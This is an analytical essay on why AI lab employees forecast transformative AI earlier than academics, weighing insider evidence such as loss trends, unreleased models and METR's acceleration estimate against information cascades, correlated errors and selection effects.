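Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, most of it routine. Spotting an error in a proof affects very few tokens, so a model could learn to do it with hardly any change in its loss. OpenAI did predict one practical skill. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, its researchers forecast how well GPT-4 would do on short programming problems, and they were accurate for most levels of difficulty. But they left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method only works on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve.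 OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also describes a reasoning test on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. They fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki placed the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at about that level, but he drew this link after the fact. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

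Labs also train models in a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he also pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The clearest example in the published figures is OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary by the Japanese site oaoage.

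Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made the models far more useful. An OpenAI employee who watched only the loss would therefore have been too pessimistic about progress for years.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Staff with access to these measurements could have watched the change for months before outsiders saw the figures. The change may be less dramatic than it looks, since OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of data, and the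 philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact. If the change is real, though, it is much stronger evidence for a short timeline than an early look at the next product.

### An estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated the value of lab employees' private information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He compared having a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information an employee would normally get, to having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know as an outsider some months in the future. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The lab employees he had asked gave similar answers, although he hadn't surveyed them systematically.

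The figure is small partly because employees learn the secrets of only one company. They hear about its rivals through gossip, as outsiders do, and their employer keeps some projects from most of its staff. Even so, Shlegeris thought that a technical employee probably has more than half of the chief executive's information advantage over a well-connected outsider. Employees' lead was also short because competition had pushed labs to release models soon after finishing them. Outsiders could learn a good deal about training from open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, because these were not far behind the best closed ones.

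Some past secrets were worth more. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and during that time its staff knew the model was much more intelligent than outsiders might have expected. The company kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months before launching it in September 2024.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the main lesson of Chinchilla before DeepMind published it in 2022. Chinchilla was a model that showed how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. Labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 280 billion in an earlier DeepMind model, but it was trained on more than four times as much text and performed better for about the same computing power. Anyone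 who knew this early knew that labs could train considerably better models on the computers they already had.

Other cases count against the insiders. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese company, was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected. Private evidence can also be a reason to expect transformative AI later. Shlegeris believes that OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that training agents on long tasks by reinforcement learning would not, by itself, produce enormous gains.

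Shlegeris's estimate agrees with the "few months at most" that Narayanan and colleagues allowed insiders in 2024, but he valued information by how much it would help him make AI go well. He put the most weight on how labs train models to behave safely and how their leaders react to signs of trouble, followed by knowledge of capabilities and then knowledge of algorithms. Someone forecasting AGI would probably reverse that order. Shlegeris himself wished he had known about Chinchilla earlier because it would have helped him predict progress.

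He is also better informed than most outsiders, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sound like leaks. A professor without such contacts would gain more than 2.5 months by joining a lab.

### A head start compared with a change of pace

Even a head start twice as long would explain little of a gap of years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will be able to take over some kind of research once it can complete tasks 64 times as long as it can today, which is six doublings. That threshold is 42 months away if task length doubles every seven months, and 24 months away if it doubles every four. Both rates are realistic, since METR originally estimated the long-run doubling time at about seven months and the pace since 2024 has been closer to four.

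If two forecasters both assume the seven-month doubling time, but one sees every model 2.5 months before the public does, the insider's date will be 2.5 months earlier than the outsider's. An outsider who knows about the delay can correct for it by subtracting 2.5 months from their own date. Assuming the four-month doubling time instead moves the date by 18 months.

A short head start doesn't show staff which trend is right, either. In 2.5 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow by 28% on the slower trend and 54% on the faster one, and measurements of a single model are too imprecise to distinguish those reliably. The trends would be easier to tell apart over the seven months that OpenAI's staff had before GPT-4's release, when the length would double on the slower trend and more than triple on the faster one.

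Private evidence can therefore explain a gap of years only if it changes the estimated rate of progress or removes a supposed obstacle. The Chinchilla result changed the rate, because it showed labs how to get more from each unit of computing power. The work that led to o1 removed an obstacle. While outsiders were asking how models would keep improving once labs ran short of text, OpenAI's researchers had found that they could train a model to reason at length and get better answers. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before, and connected this with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could see the acceleration in public test results only after it had happened.

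A secret of this kind can explain why the two groups' forecasts differ only while it stays secret. Once OpenAI released o1, a professor could draw the same conclusions from it as an OpenAI engineer. If lab staff have long expected AGI years sooner than academics do, one or two discoveries can't explain the gap. Either staff have had a steady supply of new ones, or the gap has a cause other than private evidence.

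### Stronger models behind closed doors

Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the insiders' lead at first. He thought the lead could grow again if one company pulled ahead, used its best AI for its own research and no longer felt pressure to release it. Some events in 2026 resemble this second stage.

In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, two months later. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. The company explained that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger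 "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

None of these delays was long enough to change a forecast by years. About two weeks after the news about Astra, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the step up to Mythos. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using it, so outsiders soon knew roughly what it could do.

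*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), the Axios investigation that Parekh relayed in November 2026, goes further. According to its sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, though these had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Some staff thought the labs should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

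The sources were anonymous and mostly worried about safety, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Ten days later, Anthropic provided something closer to a measurement. Kaplan's charts of the company's progress included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude available to the public. Fable 5.2 had come out only on 9 November, so the large gap in ability did not yet amount to a long lead in time.

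A decision never to release such models would matter more, because the public could then judge them only by what they produced. In mathematics, the public can already do this. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Outsiders don't need access to either model to see that AI can now do outstanding mathematics. Short timelines depend most on AI's ability to do AI research, which is harder to judge from outside because the labs keep much of the output private.

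### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own progress

Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thought that Mythos and Fable could well have used more.

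Wrong estimates of the computing power used to train a model can distort a timeline such as Aschenbrenner's. If forecasters think a model took ten times as much computing power as it did, they credit larger computers with a tenfold gain that came from better methods. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner used, half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold error equals two years of growth in computing power. Staff who knew the true figure could see that progress depended less on the speed of building data centres than outsiders thought. That justifies expecting AGI sooner only if methods keep improving.

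Whether they do may depend on how much of the research AI can take over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If this trend continued, the economic impact would be very large, and one extrapolation has Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast.

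Public estimates of the speed-up had been low for similar reasons. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated it at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only one part of researchers' labour, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments, larger training runs and more data.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They calculated a speedup of 1.9 times from test scores, with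 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

In the earlier illustration, a forecaster who thinks the pace hasn't changed expects the threshold in 42 months. At 1.9 times that pace, it is 22 months away, with a range of 15 to 28 months across METR's interval. Private evidence of this kind could account for a gap of a year or more. Internal models also affected the finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace was the same, but he thought this argument no longer worked once the internal models were on the graph.

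The acceleration may be smaller than it appears. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4 times, which would put the threshold 30 months away. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. Such tuning is a long-standing problem. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* described labs paying for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests. Staff know how much of this their own company does, while outsiders who see only the scores have to guess.

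Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about it. So even people with full access could probably still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

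The episode also allows a rare comparison between a public statement and the private one behind it. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic wrote there that this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true one could plausibly be above two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The two versions were consistent, but an outsider could have read the public one and assumed a speed-up of 1.2.

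After METR published, outside forecasters moved their forecasts closer to the labs'. The AI Futures Project had predicted much less acceleration by this point. Its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Within a week of METR's publication, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). So people who follow AI closely had lacked information that mattered to their forecasts.

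Some of it was already public. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times alongside its Opus 5.5 model. Mowshowitz argued that the labs had been saying openly for some time that their private evidence pointed to short timelines, and that anyone who found METR's report shocking should have believed them sooner. But in May, METR (2026) had found that a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company cited in a risk report, provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. So METR's later report mainly gave some outsiders a reason to trust what Anthropic had already told them.

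## How a close community can produce short timelines without private evidence

People at the labs had short timelines years before Anthropic's internal measurements in 2026 showed progress speeding up. Their community could have produced those timelines without any private evidence, even if everyone in it was honest and fairly careful. It would be enough for people to follow whoever spoke first, to count the same evidence each time they heard it, or to rely on a shared assumption that was wrong.

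### Following whoever spoke first

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how an information cascade starts. People choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private clue about which option is right and can see what earlier people chose, but not the clues those people had.

Suppose the question is whether AI will take over AI research by 2030. Yes and no start out equally likely, and each person has a clue that is right 60% of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people go with their own clue.

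The first person has only their own clue, so they follow it. The second can work out the first person's clue from their answer. If the two clues agree, the second person gives the same answer. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second person follows their own clue. Either way, the first two answers reveal the first two clues.

If the first two answers match, the third person knows of two clues on one side and has at most one on the other, so they give the same answer whatever their own clue is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's answer and is in the same position as the third was, as is everyone who comes later. If the first two answers differ, the clues cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

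The chance that the first two people are both right is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The chance that they are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Since a disagreement only restarts the process, the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), which is about 31%. That figure is the same for a group of fifty as for a group of ten thousand, because on average only about the first four people contribute anything. If 101 people had each announced their own clue and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. (In the original paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. This can hide the second person's clue, and it raises the chance of a wrong answer to about 37%.)

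Everyone in this example behaves sensibly, since a person who joins the cascade is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% if they relied on their own clue. But it would be a mistake to count a thousand people who agree as a thousand pieces of evidence.

The first speaker has a great deal of influence. If the others believe that this person is even slightly better informed than they are, the second speaker defers at once, and the whole group ends up relying on one piece of evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy used in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in order from most junior to most senior. By contrast, an employee at one frontier lab told Field and colleagues that leaders there brought up the dangers of self-improving AI themselves.

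More accurate private evidence usually makes a wrong cascade less likely. If each clue were right 70% of the time, the chance of one would fall to about 16%. But Pastine and Pastine used simulations to show that greater accuracy doesn't always reduce the chance, so the labs' better information doesn't guarantee that their staff will avoid a wrong cascade.

Still, a cascade is probably not the main reason for short timelines inside the labs. Cascades break easily because the agreement is based on very few clues, however many people have joined. A public clue as good as one person's private clue is enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if clues are right 75% of the time, a group of 1,000 ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, and 98% of the time with an average of ten public clues along the way. AI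 companies have released dozens of models since ChatGPT, and their staff still expect transformative AI soon. This is some evidence that short timelines are based on more than a few early guesses, though it would be stronger if the public tests measured the ability to direct research.

The cascade model also fits timelines less well than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a PhD for a lab, because it concerns a choice between two options and a timeline is a date. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that cascades need not form when people can give any answer on a continuous scale, because even weak private evidence moves the answer a little. An engineer whose colleagues all say 2028, but who finds the newest internal AI model disappointing, can say 2030, and the others can learn from the difference.

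The other condition for a cascade is that people see one another's conclusions but not their evidence. When they can see the evidence too, the group eventually reaches the right answer. Colleagues on the same project can show each other their results, but a lab employee can only tell a housemate who works elsewhere when they expect transformative AI, not their confidential reasons. A cascade is therefore more likely among the friends and neighbours of lab staff than among the staff themselves.

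### Counting the same evidence again

Colleagues who do share evidence can make a different mistake by failing to allow for repetition in what they hear. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who do this.

Counting the same evidence more than once can change a forecast a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab employee thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will take over AI research by 2028. The employee then hears about an internal result that is twice as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The odds should double to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. But if three colleagues honestly describe the same result and the employee treats each account as separate evidence, the odds double three times, to 8 to 4, and the probability rises to 67%.

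*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants, though not all, counted overlapping information twice, so their beliefs swung too far. The complexity of the problem was an important reason they did so. Tracing a rumour about a training run back to its source is much harder than most laboratory tasks, so intelligent researchers could easily make the same mistake.

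In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, because the group hears a well-connected person's opinion through many channels. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested this in an experiment and found that influence also depended on how many people someone listened to. If that holds in San Francisco, the people who shape opinion about timelines may be those who talk with the most people, whether or not they have seen the best evidence.

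*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) presents an earlier version of the model, in which people treat those they listen to as a representative sample of everyone with useful information. Someone whose friends mostly work at OpenAI and Anthropic would then mistake their friends' average view for the average view of experts. A professor whose colleagues all doubt that language models can reason could make the same mistake in the other direction.

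### Being wrong together

People who never speak to each other can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a thousand forecasters all rely on METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the trend overstates what AI can do in real research. All their dates will be too early, and averaging them won't remove the error.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they all make exactly the same error. The effective number of independent opinions is then

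n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

To see why, let v be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how far off that person tends to be. The average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of v/m. For n forecasts whose errors have correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging reduces the errors people make separately but not the ones they share. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

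For 1,000 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the sum is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Adding more people hardly changes the answer:

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nobody can measure the correlation between lab staff's forecast errors until the event happens, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. Staff at different labs read the same papers, look at the same charts and often move between companies. Conversation probably raises the correlation further. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people made more similar predictions when they could see one another's, which could make the crowd less accurate.

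These effects limit how much anyone should learn from the number of lab staff who agree, but they don't explain why staff agree on an early date. A cascade can settle on 2060 as easily as on 2028, repetition exaggerates whatever evidence people began with, and a shared error can go either way. The insular-culture explanation therefore also needs a reason why the community leaned towards short timelines to begin with. The labs' founders may have brought that leaning with them, since people who expect AGI in a hundred years are unlikely to start a company to build it. People may also find the belief attractive in itself.

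### What observers have seen in San Francisco

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the case for attraction in *AI Techies!*, a post on his blog Noahpinion about San Francisco's young AI scene, written soon after ChatGPT came out. Smith describes a subculture of at most a few thousand people, many of them living in group houses in a small area that one investor called "Cerebral Valley". They shared the beliefs that the AI boom was only beginning and would transform the economy, that AI would replace most jobs, and that malign AGI was a real danger. Smith thought these ideas might be largely true or largely false, but that either way they served a purpose by giving people a sense of being at the centre of something important.

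This gives the community a reason to prefer early dates, because its members wouldn't feel they were at the centre of history if they expected AGI in 2090. But Smith's subjects included start-up founders, junior investors and amateur philosophers as well as people who build models. The essay is also several years old, and it doesn't record anyone's timeline.

*The San Francisco Consensus*, by Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, is more specific about dates. Schmidt writes that AI experts argue in public about catastrophe, regulation and open models, but most of the people leading AI development agree on three points: larger models will continue to drive rapid progress, AI will bring unprecedented benefits, and the timelines are much shorter than people had expected. He writes that many experts now expect superintelligence in two to five years.

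Schmidt explained the name on a podcast by saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway" (transcript in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*). His qualification acknowledges the sampling problem that DeMarzo and colleagues described. Schmidt's acquaintances are unlikely to be typical even of the industry. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert thought rapid progress by 2030 much less likely than not. Schmidt holds a version of the view himself. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he told an audience at Harvard that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years.

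In an interview recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi about long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers. Sun asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them had no idea, and many said that there wouldn't be many jobs left. Sun found a "quiet consensus" among libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics that AI would displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

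Sun also called these "very insular communities", but was referring to the industry's failure to notice that most Americans don't want a life of leisure on a basic income. A group can be badly wrong about what strangers want and still be right about what its own technology will do next year. A consensus among researchers with different political beliefs could come from spending time together or from shared evidence, since they were all watching the same models improve.

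Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and that this discourages young people from working on safety. People get the label for being cautious, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 can avoid it by sounding pleased about the prospect. The clearest social penalty in Sun's account therefore doesn't directly push people toward shorter or longer timelines.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* covers the neighbouring community of AI safety researchers, many of whom work at the labs. They live, work and fall in love within a few buildings in a few cities. In Transformer's view, this creates a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Transformer is itself part of this network, as its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also a leading funder of AI safety research.

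The article includes one case in which the community may have influenced its members' decisions. Many young researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work in the area. A rush into a topic after respected people endorse it, followed by a retreat, looks much like a cascade, but it could equally be a reasonable bet that achieved less than people hoped. Either way, cascades most easily affect yes-or-no decisions such as whether to take up a research topic, and a forecast is not that kind of decision.

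Believing in short timelines may also make people less likely to expose their reasoning to criticism. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel that there is no time to stand around writing papers. If such people skip publication, fewer outsiders examine their reasoning, including their reasons for expecting AGI so soon. That makes an error in the forecast harder to find, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

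Scholars have described a similar loop. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies forecasting as one of four activities that hold the AI safety community together, along with online forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, follows the online debates, takes a job building language models, and keeps reading the same forums in the evenings. The student held the community's beliefs before taking the job, so the job can't have caused them.

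These accounts show that many people in AI share a social world and a set of expectations, but they don't show that the social world changed anyone's forecast. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who have the same evidence but different friends, or ask newcomers when they expect transformative AI and ask them again a year later.

### Whom forecasters defer to

More direct evidence comes from asking forecasters where they got their dates. In October 2022, Sam Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advised people who hadn't had time to form their own view to name the person they were relying on, instead of just saying "median 2040". Clarke also invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most, and 91 users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered.

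Respondents most often said they relied on their own judgment or deferred to Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common names were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (a former OpenAI researcher) and Holden Karnofsky (of Open Philanthropy). The people who ran the survey thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so in a second count they grouped the three together. Similar dates from all three would amount to fewer than three independent opinions. Respondents deferred much less to large surveys of AI researchers.

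The survey shows that a few people strongly influenced timelines in one community, as both the cascade model and the repetition model require. But anyone could answer, the respondents were forum users rather than lab staff, and it was hard to distinguish deferring to others from having one's own view. The number who said they relied on themselves may be too high, because in those circles having an independent view is more impressive than borrowing one.

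People may also not know that they are deferring. One commenter on Clarke's post argued that people who hear a technical reason for a short timeline often think the reason persuaded them, when they just trusted the speaker. Clarke agreed and admitted doing this many times. If that is common, asking lab staff whether they formed their own views will make them look more independent than they are.

One contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* publishes probabilities slightly closer to their independent view than to what they believe after considering other people's opinions, in order "to avoid deference cascades". They add that the two views are hard to separate, because their own comes from talking to many people. Deferring moves this person's median date later, although it also raises their probability of a very early date. So deference doesn't always shorten timelines, and its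 effect depends on whose opinion people trust. In 2022 that was often Cotra, whose best-known estimate for transformative AI was in the 2050s, although she had moved it earlier by then.

### Why academics may expect AGI too late

The same models apply to universities. A young academic can follow senior colleagues in dismissing AGI, hear one good objection from ten people and count it ten times, or share an outdated assumption with the rest of the department.

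Academia has a culture that could discourage predictions of short timelines. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Field and colleagues' interviewees also described a fear of seeming credulous. In such a setting, a professor may lose more credibility by wrongly predicting transformative AI in 2028 than by wrongly predicting it in 2060, a mistake many colleagues would share.

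In *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, a guest post on Alexey Guzey's website, Allen Hoskins argues that academics also have a career interest in predicting long timelines. Universities reward novelty, but the strongest models of 2023 still used a design Google had introduced in 2017. Most of the improvement since then had come from more computing power, more data and careful engineering. If that approach leads all the way to AGI, many researchers will have spent their careers on methods that turned out not to matter. Hoskins thinks they protect themselves by insisting that AGI needs deeper science and by refusing to count engineering as real progress.

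Hoskins adds that senior academics trained when neural networks barely worked and one software error could delay a project by months, so they expect the field to move slowly. They also can't test the best models before release. This lack of access supports the insider-knowledge explanation, because academics would lack that evidence whatever their culture.

Hoskins's essay offers no interviews or data to show that academics reason this way. The complaint that lab staff believe in AGI because it makes them feel important has the same weakness. The late dates the essay tries to explain resemble those in Katja Grace's surveys, which include researchers at companies as well as professors. Hoskins also predicted that most experts would not change their timelines in response to progress from larger models. Yet the median date in Grace's surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which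 would be a large and rapid change for researchers protecting their careers.

University opinion about AI safety has changed quickly too. Saphra told Transformer that it is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. We would expect such a sudden change if a cascade of scepticism had broken, but also if ChatGPT had simply persuaded academics, so the speed of the change doesn't show which happened.

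### Timelines that may have been too respectable

Social pressure may have lengthened timelines even among the people best known for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander argued on the blog Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's estimate was much too late, mainly because it used the wrong number for how fast algorithms improve. The clearest accusation came from a commenter who offered another explanation, that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had got that number right, the commenter wrote, she would have adjusted another until the answer sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

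The evidence for this suspicion was that Cotra later moved her date earlier, in line with the mood around her, and said the change came largely from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world. Alexander replied that he had looked into the suspicion and now believed it less. Only one study of algorithmic progress was available when Cotra did the work, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient figure. She rounded its estimate down, but rounding it up would still have given a date that was far too late.

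The commenter replied that Cotra's later revision had changed about five other parts of the model, all of which moved the date earlier, so the model did leave room for judgement. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date, but not that fear of ridicule stopped her. The commenter also conceded that her revision came before the release of ChatGPT, when the mood changed most, and that the theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Another reader said that adjusting forecasts by guessing at other people's motives had always been easy to justify and had always misled them.

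The dispute illustrates a general problem with the insular-culture explanation. Critics can attribute an early date to the excitement of San Francisco and a late one to the wish to seem respectable. If they can decide which way social pressure pushed after seeing a forecast, they can explain any forecast.

### When agreement is a good sign

People who share good evidence also end up agreeing. If everyone in the cascade model can see everyone else's clues, the group agrees as uniformly as it would in a cascade, but on the right answer. An outsider who sees only that lab staff agree can't tell whether the agreement came from shared evidence or from a cascade.

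Friendships within a close community can spread mistakes, but they also spread corrections. Noahpinion describes the San Francisco scene as a place where people in the same industry exchange knowledge that is hard to write down, which is a large part of why industries cluster in cities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A lab researcher may hear over dinner that a promising method has failed, while a professor in another country reads about it the following year or never. In that case, the community's closeness improves its forecasts.

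People in AI disagree openly, as defenders of the labs can also point out, but mostly about what to do about AI, and people on both sides can expect transformative AI in the same year. Sun met a few influential people in AI who would be content for machines to run the world, a view Sun didn't think was common in the labs, and Schmidt lists public quarrels over catastrophe, regulation, open models and national security. The AI experts' forecasts varied widely in the survey by Karger and colleagues, which is better evidence of independence, because such variation would be surprising if everyone were copying the same few leaders.

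A wide spread of forecasts doesn't rule out a shared error, though. Suppose lab staff's individual errors typically shift their forecasts by ten years in either direction, and a common assumption typically shifts everyone's by another five. The correlation between their errors is the shared variance divided by the total, 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. A thousand of these people would disagree by decades, yet their average forecast would be only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. A survey can measure how much they disagree today, but not the shared error, which won't show until AGI arrives or the predicted dates pass without it.

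## Who joins the labs, who leaves and what they stand to gain

A company can end up with staff who expect AGI soon just by attracting people who already expected it, even if nobody there learns anything private or persuades anyone else. To outsiders, this selection effect can look like either insider knowledge or insular culture.

Suppose that 10% of AI researchers expect AGI by 2030, and that these believers are ten times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Out of 1,000 researchers, 100 are believers and 900 are not. If 10% of the believers and 1% of the others join, the labs recruit 10 believers and 9 others. About 53% of recruits then expect AGI by 2030, compared with 10% of all researchers.

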